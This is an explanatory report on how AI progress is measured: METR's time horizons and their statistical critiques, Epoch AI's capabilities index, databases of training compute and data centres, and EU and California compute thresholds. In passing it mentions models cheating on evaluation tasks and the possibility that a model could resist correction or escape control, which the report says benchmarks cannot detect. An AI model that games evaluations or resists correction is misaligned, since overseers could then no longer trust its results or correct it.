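In fitting its logistic curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to let the data determine how human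 time converts into difficulty for AI. The spline is the same for every model.

METR had already conceded in its January note that a spline would be better than the logistic curve, but said it had kept the simpler method partly because it was easy to understand. METR later tried splines but fitted a separate one for each model, which Nguyen and Fithian think is why the results were no better.

The shared spline is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that look identical on METR's chart.

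Nguyen and Fithian tested whether their curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. They tried two versions of their method, and both scored better than a slightly improved form of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. The correction therefore mostly affects the estimates for older models and matters less for the newest ones.

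Their second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, allows for similarities within task families, and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way. If the runs were independent, the logistic method would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running a model more times on the same task therefore adds little information, and METR would gain more from adding tasks.

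Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score with no time unit. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost matched METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks but a less accurate measure of how long a task a model can do.

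The relationship could also change for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue there, since the curve might flatten again or become steeper. A horizon of 100 hours could therefore be a small or a very large improvement over 30 hours, and we cannot tell which from the current tasks.

### How far to trust the trend

None of these reanalyses contradicts METR's finding that the horizon has grown exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it, and their method does not use release dates, so it could not have built the growth into the results. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* wrote that the logistic curve is only one of many that fit reasonably well, and that the exponential trend appears with others too.

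The exact rate is less certain than ErnestScribbler's 10% suggests, because these checks all use METR's own tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. The starting year matters even more, since the doubling time measured from 2019 is more than twice as long as from 2024. The evidence supports steady, fast growth, with the horizon doubling every three to seven months depending on the period. The evidence for a new model's exact horizon is much weaker, even when that horizon is within the range of the tasks and the model doesn't cheat.

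Extending the trend adds another uncertainty. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but gave very different predictions. METR's original analysis favoured an exponential over straight-line growth and over a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling yet, but it does not show that growth will continue at the same rate.

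### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports public models' results on abilities that could speed up AI research, along with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. The new version of the measure, Time Horizon 2, includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

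The horizon still grew exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold per year. This doubling time falls between the two recent ones in Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the longer tasks gave no sign that the limits of the old collection had caused the earlier growth. The full title of the update adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

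Adding longer tasks does not solve the problem of measuring how long humans take. As tasks get longer, paying several people to attempt each one costs more, and fewer of them finish. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had to use an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. That left 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with times from human attempts, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its estimates on these. Nguyen and Fithian's warning about the shape of the scale beyond 30 hours also applies to longer tasks.

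The update also tested research judgement, which the older tasks had mostly avoided. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

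One likely explanation is that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm. METR's main collection consists largely of tasks that a program can check, so its trend is strongest for the abilities that this training improves.

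Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

These results matter for AI research automation because a system that can write and debug long programs but cannot tell a useful experiment from a useless one would still depend on people to direct it. But two exercises are little evidence of how close models are to replacing that direction. METR's own staff decided what counted as useful, and another group might have been more generous. A score of zero also hides progress, as a saturated score does, because METR cannot tell from it whether the latest models came closer to producing a useful evaluation than earlier ones did.

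### Measuring in dollars instead of hours

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that doesn't depend on how long people take to complete a fixed set of tasks. It is the budget above which a human expert starts to achieve more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. The idea came from METR's earlier tests, in which agents were often quicker than people at simple, cheap work but fell behind as budgets grew and the tasks became harder.

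The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard fastest. Since May 2024 they had cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps. The speedrun suits the trial because it is real AI research with an exact score, and its records show how much progress people have made.

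METR first estimated what that human progress cost. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that did not work. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain, and any error in it would shift every model's expenditure horizon.

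METR then gave six AI models the code that held the record in March 2026 and let each run spend up to $10,000 on computing and the model itself. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR checked the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 more closely and found that they were random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4%.

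The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the speedrun, though many were not very original. He particularly praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

The expenditure horizon avoids some of the time horizon's problems. It measures the size of an improvement, not just success or failure, and it includes the cost of experiments, which the time horizon leaves out. It also has no fixed set of tasks that a strong model could finish. However, the first results come from one project that volunteers had already optimised heavily, so the remaining gains were probably unusually hard to find. An agent might compare better with people on a newer problem, where easy improvements remain, or worse on one without such a clear score.

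## Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark results, many of which other groups have already published. This makes the index much cheaper to produce than METR's measurements, for which METR has to write tasks, pay people to attempt them and run each model itself. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one general score, and a model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks.

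Like the time horizon, the index is meant to compare models from different years. A single benchmark can rarely do this, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent models score near the maximum on easy ones.

### From benchmark results to one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and that the gap between them determines the model's score:

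score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR sets a task's difficulty by timing people, but Epoch has no such outside measure and estimates all three quantities together from the scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method assumes no trend over time.

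Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise with a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow range of capability.

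Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so some pairs of models had no benchmark in common. The method can still compare them, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model called Ash has taken only an easy benchmark and a model called Birch only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model, Cedar, has taken both benchmarks and scored 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so Cedar's capability is 1.39 ÷ 0.1, or about 14 points, above the easy benchmark's difficulty. By the same arithmetic, it is about 14 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so Birch is about 28 points more capable than Ash. Cedar's results make this comparison possible even though Ash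 and Birch share no benchmark. With only one connecting model, any error in Cedar's scores would distort the comparison, so Epoch needs many models that have taken several benchmarks.

These points have no natural zero or size. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties also makes no difference if the slopes are halved. Epoch therefore has to fix two values by convention, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Ash and Birch were those two models, Cedar would score 140. The percentage difference between two scores depends on the choice of anchors, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

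Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart on the index, also differ widely on individual mathematics tests. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 1% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 91% and 27% on its high setting. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

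According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of the index's statistical model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. The published score is the average of that range, and Epoch reports a 90% interval around it. An AI model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch recalculates all scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 161 points at the start of September 2026 to 162 two weeks later.

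Epoch AI uses a single number because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. For benchmarks in different subject areas, the median was still 0.68.

The index cannot be more reliable than the results that go into it. Companies may publish only their good scores, or train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch reduces the first problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. Training for particular tests is harder to correct for. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do it more aggressively, in which case the index would make those models look closer to the leading private ones than they are.

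### How fast the best score has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the highest capability score rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points on the public one. Epoch later analyzed whether the rate had changed.

| Models | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models before the break | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 |
| Frontier models after the break | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15 |
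| Non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 |

For the first two rows, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date to the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, and the second line was 1.85 times as steep as the first. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines usually fitted better than one, even after a penalty for complexity. Epoch did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so the analysis is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

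The other two rows separate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher when o1-mini appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models therefore brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth, and that jump probably accounts for some of the growth of 15 points a year after April 2024.

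Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration. In Epoch's data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the less than eleven months to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides this change of pace. The early scores have wide margins of error, and GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, so these figures may exaggerate the contrast.

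OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in mid-September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Recent scores have a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the order of these two is uncertain. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, gave almost exactly 166 for that week, so the best score was still rising by about 14 points a year, with no sign of a second acceleration. The same line reaches about 169 in early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model.

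If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points on the index, a gain of 14 points a year would double it about every 130 days. METR estimates that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some forecasters use this relationship between index points and time horizon to extend METR's chart, and Naam's criticism of projections on METR's scale also applies to these extensions.

The index could serve as an alarm for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data. When progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the amount of noise and the observation window. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to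 investigate, not as proof. On real data, their method put the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

### Whether the scale has equal steps

The claim that progress is "nearly twice as fast" makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch says the scale is linear and that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This seems hard to confirm, because benchmark results are good evidence that one model is better than another but much weaker evidence of how much better.

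The spacing between models comes largely from Epoch's choice to use a logistic curve for every benchmark. On that curve, improving from 50% to 80% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as improving from 80% to 94%, because each adds about 1.4 to the log-odds. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the results would determine only the order of the models, because Epoch could stretch or compress any part of the scale and adjust the curves to compensate.

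The same problem is more obvious in METR's chart. The 50% time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. On Epoch's scale, it was a gain of 5 points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two charts rank most models similarly, but Epoch's shows a nearly straight line and METR's an exponential curve. Whether AI progress is "exponential" therefore depends partly on the chart used.

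Changing the curve alone would probably not remove the 2024 acceleration, but accounting for changes in the benchmarks might. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Epoch's measure of "general capability" may have shifted towards what newer models do best, which would make progress look faster.

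METR also found faster growth from 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's collection combines very short, single-step tasks with much longer ones, and the best models moved from the first group to the second at around the same time. Longer tasks can magnify a small improvement. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration on both charts, for much the same reason.

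This argument shows that the two charts could share an error, but not that the error accounts for the whole acceleration. Epoch estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks don't automatically raise the capability scores of newer models. This correction works as long as the curves have the same basic shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also compared several possible trends on four measures by testing how well each trend predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. As a single benchmark with a shallow slope, WeirdML is less exposed to the suspected error, so its result slightly favours the sceptics.

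Progress probably sped up in 2024, but the figure of 1.85 is much less certain, and Epoch's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 does not account for these doubts about the scale. The rate since September 2024 is a better baseline because it compares reasoning models only with one another. A clear departure from 14 points a year would be harder to attribute to the 2024 change in benchmarks. However, the mix of benchmarks is still changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index.

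### How much it reveals about autonomy

Models with nearly the same general score can differ greatly in how well they handle long tasks. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 146, but METR's time horizon was 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 hours 2 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 150, but Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was twice as long.

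These differences fit a pattern that Ho and colleagues found. Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite. METR's tasks consist mostly of software work, so a general score tends to understate how well a model that is especially good at coding does on them. Across all the models that Ho and colleagues compared, the index still predicted time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Much of that accuracy comes from the large differences between old and new models, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about the newest ones.

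Epoch also publishes separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for autonomy. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 points, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. The software score is more relevant to AI research automation, but it cannot show whether software skills are improving faster than other skills because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method forces each specialised score to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

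The index also has no human baseline, so no score marks the level of a skilled researcher or the point at which a model could escape control. A benchmark score can't show whether a model would resist correction if it had the chance. The index is more useful for tracking the overall pace of progress. If AI systems began to speed up AI research substantially, the best score should rise faster, although more computing power could have the same effect. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in a November 2026 assessment of whether progress at the company had accelerated, according to the website Globaia.

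### Epoch AI as maintainer

Epoch AI raised more than $10 million in 2025 and published over a hundred pieces of work, according to Epoch AI (2026). Besides the index, it publishes individual benchmark results and data on computing power. The index's code is public, and others can reuse the data freely if they credit Epoch. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the scores, leave out benchmarks they distrust or try a different curve. This is harder with METR's time horizon, because most of its tasks are private.

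Epoch does paid work for companies whose models it ranks. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and two of its five authors worked there. Epoch says the index is an independent product and that it holds full rights to it. Because the code is open, it would be hard to secretly favour Google's models in the calculation, but a funder could still influence which questions Epoch studies.

A more serious dispute concerned OpenAI and FrontierMath, which Epoch created with the help of dozens of mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored around 2%. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, which raised the question of whether it could have used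 them to improve its score.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would check results independently using a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

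Epoch later measured 10% for the publicly released o3 on its high setting. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and may have given it more computing power, so the lower figure doesn't show that the company trained on the answers. But a verbal promise is weak protection for a benchmark that outsiders use to compare OpenAI with its competitors. FrontierMath supplies only two of the index's 41 benchmarks (Epoch counts its hardest tier separately), but the best models have already saturated many of the easier ones. An unfair advantage on FrontierMath would therefore affect the top of the ranking more than its share of the benchmarks suggests.

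## Databases of training compute, chips and data centres

The time horizon and the capabilities index both measure finished models. Epoch AI also keeps public databases of what goes into models, including the computation used in training, the chips that perform it and the data centres that house the chips. These figures are weaker evidence of what a model can do, but some are available before the model exists.

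### What the databases contain

The largest database lists AI models. By late November 2026 it had more than 3,700 entries, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each entry gives the model's training compute, number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and amount of training data, as far as Epoch AI can find or estimate them. Many entries also include hardware, cost and notes on how Epoch reached its estimates. The data come from papers, company announcements and news reports. An automated search looks for new models each week, and major ones should appear within two weeks of release. Epoch calls a model "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten highest when it was released, so a frontier model is not necessarily among the most capable.

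A second database covers more than 500 computing clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. Epoch AI has retired it in favour of its data centre records. The database included only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity in March 2025. It covered about 43% of Meta's computing power but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips. Epoch rated how likely each cluster was to exist roughly as described. It removed the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their figures to protect its sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the recorded performance and China 15%.

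The data centre database is now the main record of hardware. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Each entry gives estimates of a site's power, computing capacity and cost as construction proceeds. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and had the peak speed of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

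### Two ways of estimating training compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

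training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 operations. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, the formula uses only the active parameters.

The formula is an approximation. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10^18. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 for that model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, which is over a third too high. More than a quarter of the parameters were in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large modern model.

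The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they perform 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run of 10^27 operations would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. It would take about 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 days at 50%.

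An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch counts an operation the same in either format, so some of the growth in training compute may come from companies switching to the less precise 8-bit numbers.

When a developer reveals too little for either method, as is often the case, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. Compute figures for the most secretive companies may therefore just be inferred from their benchmark results. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, since the reasoning would be circular.

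Epoch marks its confidence in each entry with one of three labels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" means a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means a factor of about 30. Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative" because it relied on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations, the interval runs from about 10^24 to almost 10^27.

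### From cooling fans to chips

Data centres are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch searches news reports, building permits and satellite images for sites, then counts the cooling units and fans outside each building. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they draw. Epoch converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. From this it estimates how much power the computing equipment draws, and then the number of chips.

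OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the last step. Its computing equipment draws an estimated 824 megawatts. An Nvidia GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, so the site would hold about 394,000 chips if it used only GB200s. Each is as fast as 2.53 H100s, which gives about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's published estimate is 1.02 million.

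Epoch has compared its cooling estimates with figures from other sources. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate of 210.5 megawatts almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. At sites with a less direct reference figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted its method using some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has made at least one big mistake, at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it misidentified the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

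Chip users are harder to identify because companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents and separately calculates 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the spending-based figure was about a third higher than the one based on the disclosure.

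The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a biased memo could explain the gap. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. That range is still much narrower than the range around a speculative estimate of training compute.

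### Trends in late 2026

Epoch's latest figures, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, show rapid growth throughout the supply chain.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site, since August 2024 | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months |
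| Power capacity of the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 10 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | About 20 months |

Training compute has grown about fivefold each year, while the capacity of newly sold chips has recently grown 2.5-fold. This gap cannot last, because companies sustain it by giving a single training run more of their chips or more time, and both have limits. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months inefficient. It expects that growth could slow after 2027 unless companies compensate by using more chips.

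Growth in training compute may already have slowed. In July 2026, a year after xAI released Grok 4, that model's training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Fivefold growth over that year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27. Companies may not have attempted a run that large, or they may have done so without disclosing it, and the public data are not enough to tell which.

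### Why laws use training compute

The European Union's AI Act relies on compute partly because of timing. According to the Act's recitals, developers have to allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold. They can't test capabilities until they have a model, and the recitals add that people may understand its full abilities better only after its release. The Act describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of capability.

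Large training runs also need buildings that are hard to hide. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, which gives outsiders some warning. If all the chips at Colossus 2 worked on one training run with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 operations in under two and a half hours and 10^27 in about ten days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI. An image cannot show what the chips are doing, so outsiders who can see that a company has the capacity for a very large run still need its records to know whether one took place.

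In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk, under the text in force since July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* says the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the classification is wrong.

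Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may even apply to models that a company never releases. This matters for tracking autonomy because companies use internal models for their own AI research.

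California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this size and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

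A fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations would be released by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10^26. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the EU threshold, so crossing it no longer shows that a model is near the frontier.

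### How well compute predicts autonomy

More training compute usually produces a better model if the training methods stay the same, but methods can change quickly, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at tasks such as coding. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the last. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

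OpenAI instead put more effort into post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text in pretraining. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training so much that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is rough and depends on the benchmark. It also expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training would soon become expensive too.

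A regulator tracking only training compute would have missed much of the progress in AI after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Over the next two and a half years, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet Epoch's capabilities index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Training compute can also overstate a model's capabilities. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that it was not clearly better than smaller competitors.

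It is also unclear which operations to count. A company can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and the small model then benefits from compute that does not appear in its own total. Anthropic accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

Training compute also excludes the experiments that come before the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used financial disclosures from MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai, to check an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If AI systems began to automate research, much of their work would fall within the other 77% to 90% of spending.

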